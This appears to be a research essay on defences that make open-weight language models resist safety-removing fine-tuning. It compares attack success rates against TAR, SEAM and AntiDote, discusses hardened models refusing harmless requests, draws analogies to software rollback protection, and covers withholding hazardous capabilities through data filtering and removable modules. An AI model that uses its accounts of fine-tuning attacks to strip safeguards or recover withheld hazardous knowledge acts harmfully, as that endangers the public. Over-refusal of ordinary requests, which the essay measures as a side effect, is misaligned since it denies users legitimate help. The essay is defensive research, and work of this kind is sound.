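*TamperBench* did not cover SEAM. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained their own TAR and SEAM versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and attacked them without fine-tuning. On BeaverTails, a set of harmful questions, this raised the attack success rate from 5% to 26% for TAR, from 2% to 73% for SEAM, and from 13% to 85% for the undefended model. SEAM's poor result makes sense, because its trap only works if the attacker trains the model.

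These figures count a question as answered if any of 96 variants of the attack got a harmful answer. With a single variant chosen in advance, the attack succeeded 58% of the time against SEAM and only 6% of the time against TAR, so TAR looks considerably stronger than the headline figure suggests. But in an experiment with a different set-up, the same kind of attack succeeded 83% of the time against TAR and 98% against SEAM. It is hard to say how much protection TAR gives when its results vary this much within one paper.

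That experiment also included fine-tuning, the attack both defences are meant to stop. Fine-tuning succeeded 77% of the time on the undefended model, 73% with SEAM and 50% with TAR. SEAM should have left the attacker with either a safe model or a useless one, but in most cases it seems to have done neither. Kuo and colleagues trained their version of SEAM on different data from Wang and colleagues, which may have made it weaker.

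They then added their own attack to those that a model trains against. Combined with TAR, this reduced the success rate of the attack without fine-tuning from 83% to 67%, and that of the fine-tuning attack from 50% to 43%. The defence still often failed against both, and this kind of training requires the developer to anticipate each attack.

### The same update for owner and attacker

Anyone who fine-tunes a model, for whatever purpose, repeatedly calculates

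new θ = θ − η g

where g is the gradient on the examples they chose. Nothing in this formula identifies the person doing the training. A defence inside the weights can respond only to the examples, so it will obstruct an owner to the extent that the owner's examples resemble an attacker's.

For many tasks, safeguards trained to resist removal won't interfere with later training. A company that trains a model to sort news stories uses data that has little in common with instructions for making a weapon. With SEAM, such training might even strengthen the safeguard at first. The dot product g_h · g_u is the same in either order, so if harmful training makes the model less useful, useful training should make harmful answers less likely. Wang and colleagues tested whether SEAM models can still learn on tasks of this kind: judging the sentiment of film reviews, sorting news, solving school mathematics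 problems and following general instructions.

Correcting over-refusal is a harder case. A hospital whose model refuses questions about treating overdoses would fine-tune it on alarming questions paired with direct answers, and an attacker's examples have the same form. A small calculation shows what could happen with SEAM. Let g_h and g_u each have length 1 and a cosine of −0.8, and suppose that the gradient on the hospital's examples is 0.6 g_h + 0.4 g_u, so that it looks somewhat more like an attack than like ordinary training. One step then changes the loss on useful tasks by

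−η (0.6 × (−0.8) + 0.4 × 1) = +0.08η

The loss goes up, so the model gets worse at its other work as it learns the correction. Without SEAM's trap, the two gradients might be at right angles, and the same step would have lowered the loss by 0.4η. The hospital could compensate by adding more ordinary examples. If the mix were 0.4 correction and 0.6 ordinary examples, the loss would fall by 0.28η. But an attacker can do this too, so a defence that allowed the hospital's correction for this reason would also allow the attack.

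None of these papers directly tests whether an owner can correct over-refusal in a hardened model. Most of the available evidence comes from tasks that have little to do with the safeguard, and the results on those tasks are encouraging. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned three sealed models on harmless data, the models' loss after two passes through the data was within 0.005 of the undefended models' loss.

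*AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal) makes the strongest claim that hardening need not reduce usefulness. Its method resembles TAR, but replaces the simulated fine-tuning with a second neural network. This network generates a harmful adapter from the model's internal states in a single pass, which takes much less compute than running an attack. Training alternates between the network, which learns to produce adapters that make the model give harmful answers, and the model, which learns to stay safe with those adapters attached. The model is trained for usefulness with the adapter removed, so that safety and usefulness training interfere less with each other.

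Sanyal and colleagues report that AntiDote reduces performance on tests of general ability by less than 0.5%. After fine-tuning on four standard benchmarks, AntiDote models averaged 66.4% accuracy and gave harmful answers 6.3% of the time. Models with ordinary safety training averaged 66.2% accuracy and gave harmful answers 15.2% of the time. However, a fifth of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, so these figures don't isolate the effect on an owner who fine-tunes with clean data. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, school mathematics, everyday situations and logic, none of which requires the model to answer questions that a safeguard blocks.

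The attacks in that study were probably also easier to resist than those in *TamperBench*. In Sanyal and colleagues' tests, Booster reduced harmful answers from a 27-billion-weight model from 44% to 13.5%. But under Hossain and colleagues' full-strength attacks, the two instruction-tuned models protected with Booster were about as harmful as undefended ones. AntiDote's small effect on usefulness is promising, but these studies don't show that a model protected with it stays both useful and resistant under stronger attacks.

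Qi and colleagues found that permitted text can bring back hazardous knowledge, which is the most relevant evidence for corrections on topics close to what the safeguard covers. If a laboratory fine-tunes the TAR model on harmless biology so that it stops refusing harmless questions, the training might also remove the protection against hazardous ones. The defence doesn't block the owner's correction, but the owner may be unable to make it without losing the safeguard.

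### Lost ability and new refusals

Hardening also has drawbacks for people who never fine-tune the model. Kuo and colleagues measured three of them on the same 8-billion-weight Llama model. The last column shows how closely answers to everyday instructions match reference answers; higher is better.

| Version | General knowledge (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Match with reference answers |
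|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 68.0 | 0.1 | 31.6 |
| SEAM | 63.0 | 2.6 | 31.3 |
| TAR | 47.4 | 2.4 | 28.9 |

TAR lowered general knowledge scores by about 20 percentage points, more than the 10 to 12 that Tamirisa and colleagues reported, though the two teams trained it for different purposes and on different data. SEAM lowered them considerably less, but it also offered less protection in these tests.

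Even small refusal rates matter here, because the requests were ordinary instructions that a model has no reason to refuse. The models would probably refuse harmless questions that sound alarming more often. The effect was also larger in smaller models. A TAR version of a 1-billion-weight Llama model refused 5.4% of the harmless requests, compared with 0.5% for the undefended one. On a small Gemma model, the extra training against Kuo and colleagues' own attack raised refusals from 0% to 11% when used alone, but reduced them from 13.5% to 5% when added to TAR.

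These side effects make later correction more important. A hardened model is more likely to refuse requests it should answer, and the owner would usually fix this with the kind of training that hardening is meant to resist.

Attackers can overcome current defences, so a skilled owner probably could too. But an attacker can keep trying and tolerate some damage to the model's other behaviour. An owner such as a hospital has to fix the over-refusal without weakening the other safeguards or making the model less accurate, and then test that it has done so. A defence that only makes fine-tuning less reliable may therefore hinder the hospital more than the attacker.

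### The developer's private checkpoint

Someone who favours hardening can reply that the developer never has to correct the hardened model. The developer can keep a private checkpoint from before the hardening, make the correction there, and harden the result again. If c is the correction, the new release is

W + c + Δ′

The developer needs a new Δ′ because the old Δ came from training on W and may not work properly on W + c. The developer already has an unhardened version of the model, because gradient sealing starts from the original weights and AntiDote trains its defence as an adapter on a fixed base model.

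This is a good answer for the developer, and it mainly requires computing and testing. TAR's main experiments used 750 rounds of training against simulated attacks, while SEAM took 500 ordinary training steps plus the extra gradient calculations. Given Qi and colleagues' results, the developer should also repeat each attack several times on every new release, because a new round of hardening might be weaker than the last. The developer also has to keep the private checkpoint secure, since anyone who stole it would have no hardening to overcome.

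The hospital can't recover W because it has only the hardened file, W + Δ, and no record of Δ. Publishing W or Δ for downstream users would also let attackers bypass the hardening. The developer could send W privately to users it trusts, but each recipient would add another possible source of leaks.

The hospital can ask the developer for a corrected release, but the developer may be slow, may have stopped supporting the model, or may disagree that the refusal is a mistake. One public release also can't suit users who want different corrections. For example, a hospital needs answers to questions about overdoses, but a company running a homework helper for children would prefer its model to refuse them.

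Even a good correction may come after the hospital has fine-tuned the old release on its own documents. The hospital will then probably have to repeat that training on the new release and test the result again. Until then, it can accept the refusals, switch to another model, or try to fine-tune the hardened model itself and risk damaging it. The developer doesn't face these choices because it has the private checkpoint.

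## How software restricts who may undo a security fix

A security fix sometimes breaks something, so the people who run the software need a way to undo it, but an attacker who undoes it can exploit the old flaw again. Software vendors faced this conflict long before AI developers did. Developers who harden a model try to solve it inside the weights, where nothing distinguishes a hospital's training run from an attacker's. Software vendors usually leave the fix easy to undo and have the machine that runs the software restrict who may undo it.

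### Removing a patch and keeping it installed

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes advice on patching for large organisations. Souppaya and Scarfone's *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (2022) includes these steps:

1. Validate the patch by confirming that it comes from the right source and that nobody has altered it.
2. Test it for faults.
3. Install it and resolve any problems it causes.
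4. Verify that the installation succeeded and the patch has taken effect.
5. Monitor the machine to confirm that the patch is still there.

An organisation may resolve a problem with a patch by uninstalling it, going back to the previous version or restoring the machine from a backup. Monitoring means checking that no user or attacker has uninstalled the patch, and that nobody has restored an unpatched version from a backup. Restoring a backup can therefore be a remedy or a warning sign, depending on whether the organisation decided to do it. The same is true of subtracting Δ from a model.

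Verification matters for models too, because rounding can erase most of a small adapter even when an operator merges it correctly.

Testing a patch thoroughly makes it less likely to disrupt work, but it also gives attackers more time to use the flaw. Souppaya and Scarfone want organisations to stop delaying patches for fear of disruption, because organisations can largely control a disruption from patching but not one from an attack. That argument is stronger if the organisation can undo a bad patch.

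Most people who remove a patch probably mean no harm. According to Microsoft's *Understanding the risks*, the most common reason for uninstalling an update is that something stopped working. In advice for makers of connected devices, NIST (2020) noted that some organisations want to be able to restore the earlier version if an update breaks a critical application, while others want to prevent any return to a vulnerable version. *Implementing the 10 Security Goals*, from PSA Certified, a certification scheme for such devices, quotes this advice and concludes that returning to an earlier version should be possible for recovery "but only if authorized".

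### A version number that only rises

Android's rollback protection is meant to stop downgrade attacks, which are unauthorised returns to an older version with a known flaw. Android's documentation describes an attacker who has control of a phone only until it restarts. The attacker installs such a version of Android, restarts the phone into it, and uses the flaw to take permanent control.

Checking signatures doesn't stop someone from undoing a fix by installing an older release. To sign a release, the vendor calculates a short fingerprint of the software and processes it with a secret key. A phone holds the matching public key, which can check a signature but not create one. An altered release fails the check, but an old release passes because the vendor signed it.

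Android therefore adds a number, as the Android developers' technical notes explain:

1. The vendor puts a rollback number in the signed part of each release and raises it as it fixes security flaws.
2. The phone stores the highest number it has accepted so far in tamper-evident storage, which means that it can detect whether the operating system has interfered with the record.
3. At each start, the phone checks the signature and runs the release only if its number is at least as high as the stored one.

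Suppose version 4 has a serious flaw, version 5 fixes it, and version 6 fixes a minor flaw. Each release uses its version number as its rollback number, and the phone is running version 5.

| Event | Stored number | Version offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker tries to install the flawed release | 5 | 4 | Refused |
| The vendor sends an update | 5 | 6 | Runs on trial |
| Version 6 fails during the trial | 5 | 5 | Runs |
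| Version 6 passes the trial but a fault appears later | 6 | 5 | Refused |
| The vendor reissues the old code with a new number | 6 | 7 | Runs |

A phone that keeps two copies of the system can try out a new version. It doesn't raise its stored number until it has marked the new version as successful, so it can return to version 5 if version 6 won't start properly.

If the fault in version 6 only appears a week later, the stored number is already 6 and the phone refuses version 5. The vendor can then take the code from version 5, number it 7, sign it and send it out. MITRE's *MID-030*, part of a catalogue of threats and defences for devices, notes that vendors can still go back in this way. Once version 7 has been shown to work, the phone stores 7 and refuses all earlier releases, including the original version 5, although it is now running almost the same code. This repairs the owner's phone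 without ever letting an attacker install version 4.

Even an attacker with a perfect copy of version 5 can't change its version number without the vendor's secret key. The key gives the vendor an advantage over outsiders that the weights of an open model can't, because outsiders have the weights too.

The phone compares only version numbers, so version 7 brings back the minor flaw that version 6 had fixed. The vendor would do better to keep that fix and remove only the faulty part, if it can separate them in time. OpenAI had the same difficulty when it restored an earlier version of GPT-4o.

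### When to raise the number

MITRE compares two ways to time the increase in a device's stored version number. If the device raises the number as soon as a new version loads and passes its security checks, neither attackers nor a user who discovers a fault can return to the old version. If the device waits for a message from a management service confirming that the new version works, both can go back until the message arrives. An attacker may also be able to disable the device by blocking the message, or by raising the stored number so far that no real release can match it. MITRE advises designers to consider carefully whether they want rollback protection.

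A vendor can reduce the inconvenience by raising the number only for security fixes. Trusted Firmware-M's *Rollback protection in TF-M secure boot* describes a security counter separate from the release number. If version 6 had only added features, it could have kept version 5's counter, and the device would have accepted either version. The owner could then undo ordinary changes but not security fixes.

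However, the protection works only if vendors raise the number. CopperheadOS is a security-focused version of Android, and its *Verified boot / remote attestation* complains that device makers are reluctant to do this for the firmware that starts before Android. Firmware is the built-in software that starts a device and runs its components. The makers may want to keep testing older releases of Android with older firmware. If they don't raise the number, the flawed and fixed versions have the same one, and the device accepts both.

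This is one developer's opinion from around the time of Google's Pixel 2 phone, and it includes no figures, so it doesn't show how common the practice is. The motive is plausible, though, because some devices record the number by permanently changing tiny fuses in the chip, so the maker can't lower it again. PSA Certified adds that chip makers have to include enough fuses for all the updates they expect.

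### Authentic and authorised versions

Reissuing old code as version 7 requires the vendor's cooperation, and an owner may need to go back to the old code without it. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017), a NIST draft that was later released in final form, addressed this problem.

The draft distinguishes authentic updates from authorised ones. An update is authentic if it comes from a trusted source, usually the manufacturer, and nobody has altered it. The manufacturer's signature shows that an update is authentic. An update is authorised if someone with the right to do so, normally the device's owner, has permitted its installation. Under the draft, a device's update mechanism must be able to block unauthorised returns to an "earlier authentic version" with a security weakness. Regenscheid also notes that returning to an earlier version can help a device recover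 from a faulty update, so a device may allow it with suitable controls.

One control is to require someone at the machine to approve the change, for example by pressing a physical button. Malware can't press it, and the machine doesn't accept an instruction from a remote console instead. This stops remote attackers but not a dishonest administrator or anyone else who can reach the machine.

Automatic recovery has a different weakness. A device that detects damaged firmware may restore a saved version, but this could be the same version that the attacker broke into. The attacker can then break in again, and the cycle of attack and recovery repeats. An AI provider that automatically restored its last checkpoint after an attack could have the same problem.

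### Windows Downdate

In August 2024 Alon Leviev, a researcher at the security company SafeBreach, showed what happens when this protection is missing. In SafeBreach's *Windows Downdate* (2024), he describes replacing core parts of a fully patched Windows system, including its kernel, with older versions. Windows still reported that it was fully updated, but it could no longer install new updates, and recovery and scanning tools found nothing wrong. SecurityWeek's *Windows Update Flaws Allow Undetectable Downgrade Attacks* reports that Leviev told the Black Hat security conference he had made the machine vulnerable to thousands of flaws that Microsoft had already fixed.

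He also switched off a group of security features that use virtualisation to isolate secrets from the rest of Windows. Doing so should have required someone to approve the change at the machine, but he did it without physical access.

An organisation that followed NIST's steps might not have noticed the attack, because the attacker would have made the computer report that its patches were in place.

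The attacker needs administrator privileges to begin with, so the attack only helps someone who has already broken into a computer gain deeper control, much as in Android's example. Real attackers use downgrades too. Leviev took the idea from BlackLotus, malware that downgraded part of Windows in 2023, and MITRE's *TID-216* describes a group called BlackTech that has downgraded Cisco firmware.

SafeBreach told Microsoft about the problem in February 2024. Microsoft said it had to block many old files and test the changes carefully to avoid breaking other things. It finished fixing the flaw involving outdated system files in July 2025, about 17 months after the report, according to the copy of its notice in cert.dk's *CVE-2024-21302 (GCVE-0-2024-21302)* (2024).

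Microsoft's *Guidance for blocking rollback of Virtualization-based Security (VBS) related security updates* (2024) describes a choice that the fixes offer owners. By default, each time Windows starts, it now loads a signed policy that blocks outdated versions of the files behind these security features. The protection lasts for that session, and the computer still starts if someone uninstalls the update.

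Administrators can add a stricter policy and lock it into the computer's firmware. Nobody can undo this by uninstalling updates, using a restore point or reformatting the disk. If they try, the computer may fail to start and show no error message. To remove the lock, the owner first has to turn off Secure Boot, the feature that checks software as the computer starts.

Some newer versions of Windows also tie the encryption keys for protected data to the policy. Users of these systems can roll back one update and still reach the data, but only if the stricter policy is not in use. Even with control of the whole operating system, Microsoft hasn't found a setting that lets owners roll back updates freely while preventing attackers from rolling back any.

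### Known Issue Rollback

Microsoft has a much more convenient system for undoing fixes to ordinary faults. *Known Issue Rollback* (Vernon, 2021) explains that developers who fix a bug keep the old code next to the new code and add a switch between them. If the fix causes trouble, Microsoft can switch home computers back to the old code over the internet, and companies can switch theirs back through their own settings. The rest of the update stays in place. In 2021, about 80% of fixes for recent versions of Windows 10 had such a switch.

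In April 2020 an optional update stopped some games from running because Windows no longer recognised add-ons that people had bought. Microsoft noticed about a dozen complaints on social media on 27 April and found the cause two days later. It decided that evening to switch off the fix responsible, and had changed the setting on 145 million computers by 6 pm the next day and 236 million by 3 May. Only 170,000 computers had installed the update by the time Microsoft found the cause, so on nearly all the others the change prevented the fault from appearing.

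Known Issue Rollback does not cover security fixes. According to Vernon, this is because the method leaves the old code on the computer, and the code that a security fix replaces is usually easier to exploit. Microsoft's technical documentation, *Known Issue Rollback*, still states this restriction. Users can often uninstall a whole security update, but they can't use Known Issue Rollback to switch off one security fix and keep the rest.

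A detachable safety patch has much the same structure, since the old model is still present and the new behaviour can be turned off. But Microsoft's reason for leaving out the switch applies here only if attackers would otherwise find the old behaviour hard to get, which is rarely true of open-weight models at present.

### Hardware that the user controls

Signatures and version numbers work because a trusted machine will not run software that fails the check. An AI provider can set up its servers the same way, so that they load a model and patch only if the provider has signed them together and their version number is high enough. This could stop an intruder, or an engineer using an old backup, from restoring a checkpoint with a known fault. If the newest patch proved harmful, the provider could reissue the previous one with a higher number, like version 7 in the example.

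A version number doesn't help much when a customer's fine-tuning damages a safeguard on a hosted model. Fine-tuning produces a new model, which the provider would presumably sign and give a current number. The provider has to test the model's behaviour to find the damage.

Someone who downloads an open-weight model chooses the program that runs it and can use one that loads any version without checks. The weights are only a file of numbers, so they can't prevent this. The developer could publish a higher version number, but it can't make that person's computer reject older versions, and it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

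The analogy also fails on who needs protection from whom. Many Android phones let their owners turn the checks off. The owner has to confirm this on the phone itself, which then erases their data and resets the stored rollback numbers to zero. The phone will then start with software that fails the checks, though it displays a warning for at least ten seconds each time. This is a sensible compromise because the checks mainly protect the owner from other people. A thief who turns the checks off loses the data they may have wanted, and malware can't confirm the change by hand.

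The person running an open-weight model may be the attacker, and the people at risk may be elsewhere, so requiring that person to press a button would prove nothing useful. The threat of losing data would not deter an attacker either, because they want the model and can download it again.

Some phones can't be unlocked at all. The AI equivalent would be a model that runs only on locked machines, but its developer would then no longer be offering weights that anyone can run and change.

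Software protection is still useful for open-weight models when the person using the model doesn't control the computer. If a hospital runs a patched model on its own servers and its staff can only send questions, the hospital can enforce signature and version checks just as a large provider would. It has to decide for itself who may authorise a rollback.

The hospital could also check machines that it doesn't run directly. On Windows, a security chip protects a record of which policy the computer loaded at startup, and Microsoft's services can refuse to certify the computer as healthy if the policy is too old. The hospital might use a similar record to deny patient files to any computer that isn't running the patched model. This works because the user needs something from the hospital. It wouldn't stop someone who runs a model at home to get harmful answers, because that person doesn't need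 access to anyone else's systems.

### Signatures for honest users

A developer can still sign an open-weight model so that honest users can tell whether they have the right version. The developer would publish a signed list containing the version number, the patch's strength, and fingerprints of the base weights and the patch. The user's software would calculate the fingerprints of the downloaded files and compare them with the list. If someone had left out the patch or changed a single weight, the files would not match the list.

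This would be useful to a hospital that gets its model from a public site where strangers also post altered copies. The software has to treat a missing signature as a failure, because otherwise someone could remove the list along with the patch. It also needs a trustworthy way to get the newest version number, since the signature on an old release stays valid. In NIST's terms, this would help the hospital validate the patch when it arrives and monitor whether it is still there.

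A valid signature doesn't mean the patch works. Han and Takahashi's patch made some models worse, and a signature on it would have been valid for those models too.

Honest users also change models, and each change breaks the match with the developer's fingerprints. For example, the hospital might merge the patch, round the weights to 4 bits to save memory, or fine-tune the model on its own documents. It could sign the changed model itself so that its computers recognise it. But the developer's signature would no longer cover the model the hospital uses, and the hospital would have to test whether the patch still works.

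## Withholding a capability while keeping the means to restore it

Developers can't control what people do with a model's weights after publishing them, but they can choose which weights to publish. If a developer publishes a model without the part that gives it a dangerous capability, and keeps that part, the developer can restore the capability by putting the part back, while everyone else would have to rebuild it.

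Let W be the full model and K the part that the developer holds back. Then

released model = W − K

so the change Δ is −K, and the developer undoes it exactly by adding K.

Keeping K secret is useful only if outsiders can't easily rebuild it from what remains. Unlearning fails because the knowledge is still in the released weights, and a few steps of fine-tuning bring it back. Several groups have therefore tried to design the original training so that the knowledge stays out of the published weights.

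### Filtering the training data

The most direct way to keep a subject out of a model is to keep it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on all the available text and others on text without hazardous biology. Their filter had two stages. The first searched for documents containing at least two words from a list, and the second used a small language model to check whether those documents concerned the target subjects. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the word search flagged, about 8% of those in the main phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

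The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests unrelated to biology. O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of text about hazardous biology. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as the best defences that developers add after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, another name for the representation rerouting that Che and colleagues tested.

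O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. They think good training text may be harder to get than computing power, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. That figure includes the cost of writing the test questions, so the text alone may have cost much less.

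Their models were also weak by current standards. They had no chat training, and the unfiltered one answered only about half of the WMDP biology questions correctly. Always picking the longest answer would score 46%, so the researchers relied on harder versions of the test. The results show that filtering can work at this size, but a much more capable model might work out some of the missing material from related subjects.

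O'Brien and colleagues tested how well a filtered model can use hazardous information in its prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions that were easy to answer with the summary of a particular biology paper and hard without it. The filtered models did well when they had the summary. Adding circuit breaking made them fail even with the summary, but no combination of defences held up when the models were both fine-tuned and given the summary.

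### Where filtering works less well

Casper and colleagues cite a less encouraging result from Wallace and colleagues (2025), who found filtering ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. The details of the filter may explain the difference. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how much computing they used to filter it, so the two cases are hard to compare.

Filtering training data also seems to work only for some kinds of behaviour. It seems to work for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to answer harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on text filtered for harmful content, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered text. They think this is because technical facts are precise and come from a small share of the documents,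 whereas a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be rude. If that is right, filtering would not durably stop a customer-service chatbot from swearing at people.

A filtering mistake in either direction may force the developer to retrain the model from scratch. If the filter removed too much, the developer still has the documents and can train the finished model on them. But a model that resists learning hazardous biology from 300 million tokens may be almost as slow to learn useful biology that the filter removed by mistake. If the filter removed too little, the hazardous knowledge is in the weights, and the only alternative to retraining is unlearning.

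The Chinese company Moonshot tried to limit misuse of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from October 2026, by filtering material related to cyberattacks out of its training data (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, while a version trained without the filtering solved 90.5%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. The filtering therefore prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

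K3.1 Pro has the same base model as K3 and differs mainly in its later training (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so the filtering did not start from scratch and could hardly have removed what the base already contained. Hacking also depends on skills that ordinary programming requires, and K3.1 Pro scored within a point of one of the best closed models on a coding test. Casper and colleagues list the overlap between attacking and defending computers as an open problem for filtering.

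If Moonshot kept the version without the cuts, it can return to the higher score whenever it likes, and outsiders can't. But withholding a capability does little if people can download it from someone else. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7% on the same test, so outsiders have little reason to rebuild the missing 9.5 points.

### Confining a subject to part of the model

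Filtering dangerous documents out of the training data doesn't, on its own, give the developer a set of weights that can be added back to restore the capability. A developer who wants models with and without the capability therefore has to pay for two training runs. Alternatively, the developer can train one model on all the data and direct what it learns about the dangerous subject into weights that can be removed later.

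Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, call their version of this selective gradient masking. They reserve a small share of the weights in each layer for the target subject. In one experiment this was 1 of 32 attention heads, the parts that carry information between tokens, and 64 of 2,048 units in another part of the layer. What happens in training depends on the label of the text:

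| Text | Weights in use | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | All | Reserved only |
| Labelled as something else | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| No clear label | All | All |

The training in the first row keeps the dangerous subject out of the shared weights, and the training in the second teaches the model to work without the reserved weights. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. Shilov and colleagues wanted to remove the knowledge permanently, but a developer who saved the reserved weights before zeroing them could restore the full model exactly.

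The third row covers labelling errors, which are common. Shilov and colleagues put the precision of O'Brien and colleagues' biology classifier at 44%, so more than half of the documents it flagged didn't belong to the target. A looser filter would let more dangerous text through. With masking, the developer can leave doubtful documents unlabelled. Once training on clearly labelled examples has made the reserved weights good at the subject, similar unlabelled text mostly changes those weights too.

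To test this, researchers trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish and then removed its ability to use Spanish. When some of the Spanish text was unlabeled, masking removed the language more thoroughly than filtering did, but the masked model was somewhat worse at English.

They also trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. At any given level of general ability, the masked model knew less biology than models trained on filtered articles, but it needed about 6% more computing to learn general knowledge. To measure durability, they counted how much biology text each model needed to reach the level of an ordinary one. A model treated with the unlearning method RMU needed 13 million tokens, a model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million, and the masked model needed 92 million. A stricter filter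 that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science matched the masked model's result.

### Separate modules for separate subjects

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds small removable modules to the model before training begins.

Each layer of a language model contains a block called an MLP, which processes each token's vector separately. GRAM puts several smaller MLPs beside it, one for each restricted subject. The original MLP and all the other shared parts of the model make up the core. For an input vector h, the output of these blocks is

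h_out = m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + m_N E_N(h)

where E₁ is the core's MLP, E₂ to E_N are the modules, and each m is 1 if that block is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on, so m₁ is always 1. Suppose the core's MLP outputs (2.0, 1.0) for some token and the virology module outputs (0.5, −0.3). With the module on, the layer passes on (2.5, 0.7). With it off, the layer passes on (2.0, 1.0).

The training text comes in batches with labels, and the label decides which parts learn:

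1. On a batch of general text, the core always runs and learns. Some of the time, the software also turns on one module at random, and that module learns too. This gets the core used to working with and without modules.
2. On a batch of virology text, the core and the virology module run together. The module always learns from the batch, but the core learns from it only some of the time. The other modules stay off and do not change.
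3. After training, the developer sets m to 0 for each subject it wants to withhold.

For a hosted model, the developer can carry out the third step by setting m to 0, and the module can stay on the server. For an open-weight release, the developer has to delete the module's weights from the file, because if it published them with m set to 0, anyone could set m back to 1.

The core has to learn from some virology batches so that it can work with the module. Roland and colleagues varied how many of the restricted batches the core learned from, using a collection of children's stories. Letting it learn from all of them gave the best results on topics the developer kept, but also left far more of the removed topics in the core.

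### Measuring what is left

Roland and colleagues compare models by loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A given difference in loss is hard to interpret, because early in training the loss falls quickly and later on a small improvement takes a lot of computing. They therefore convert it into a compute ratio. Let s(ℓ) be the number of steps after which an ordinary model, trained on all the text, reached loss ℓ on a subject. Then

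compute ratio = s(loss of the tested model) ÷ s(final loss of the ordinary model)

If the ordinary model trained for 10,000 steps, and the tested model predicts virology text as well as the ordinary one did after 6,000, the ratio is 0.6. Even a model that has never seen virology scores well above zero, because much of the skill in predicting a virology paper is ordinary English, which the core learns anyway. A ratio of 0.6 therefore doesn't mean that the tested model knows 60% of virology.

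The first experiment used a model with only 26 million weights and about two million computer-written children's stories on 48 topics, four of which were restricted. The table gives average compute ratios, and the last column gives those for the removed topics after an attempt to restore them by fine-tuning.

| Method | Other stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
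| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtered core plus adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM almost matches filtering in every column, even though filtering required a separate training run for each version. Unlearning looked acceptable until the fine-tuning reversed nearly all of it.

One example of the effect comes from a story prompt in which a boy called Samuel wakes before dawn to a strange whirring noise outside his home. With the module for alien encounters on, the model wrote that he found a small glowing alien in the yard. With the module off, the story still made sense but had no aliens, and Samuel instead saw tiny robots working in the fields.

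### Dual-use subjects and larger models

The more realistic test used a model with 800 million weights. Its general text came from the web, scientific papers and computer code. The restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each subject had about 40 million tokens, compared with 16 billion for the core. GRAM's results were again close to those of filtering, both on general text and on the subjects it kept or removed.

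The saving in training compute is fivefold because Roland and colleagues wanted five versions of the model, one with no restricted subjects and four with one each. Filtering takes five training runs and GRAM takes one. A developer who only wants a restricted public model and a full private one would need two runs with ordinary methods, so GRAM would halve the compute. The saving could be much larger with more subjects, since even four modules can be on or off in 16 combinations.

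Ordinary adapters did about as well as GRAM in this test. The developer trains a core on filtered text and then trains a low-rank adapter for each restricted subject. Unlike in the usual safety patch, the removable file contains the dangerous knowledge instead of the safeguard, so an outsider who leaves it out gets the safer model. Adapters are also easier to adopt than GRAM because developers already know how to build and serve them.

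GRAM's virology score held steady when all four modules were on, while the adapters interfered with each other. GRAM also handled missing labels much better. Roland and colleagues tested this on a 400-million-weight model by hiding the labels of half the training text. With all the restricted subjects removed, GRAM's compute ratio on those subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for both filtering and adapters, which had to treat unlabelled text as general text. GRAM was slightly worse on general text (0.96 against 0.99). Real training data has plenty of labelling errors, so GRAM's tolerance of missing labels may be the best reason to choose it.

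They also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. In larger models, removing a subject led to a wider gap with an ordinary model on that subject, while the gap on the remaining subjects stayed small. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering throughout. But they trained only one model per method at the two largest sizes, and GRAM's virology score at 5 billion weights was higher than the trend. They attribute this to not adjusting for a change in how they combined training updates at that size. The trend is encouraging, but 5 billion weights is a very small fraction of the nearly 3 trillion in Kimi K3.

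### A small recovery test

In the dual-use and scaling experiments, Roland and colleagues tried to recover each removed subject by fine-tuning on 512 text sequences, about half a million tokens. For the story model, they used only 128 short sequences per topic. They describe this as a limited adversary and expect a larger attack to recover part of the capability, even from filtered models.

In the story experiment, GRAM scored 0.95 on topics with the module on and 0.77 with it off. Even the smallest fine-tuning attack raised the score with the module off to 0.86, so by this measure the attacker recovered about half of what the developer had removed. The same was true of the filtered models, so the problem isn't specific to GRAM.

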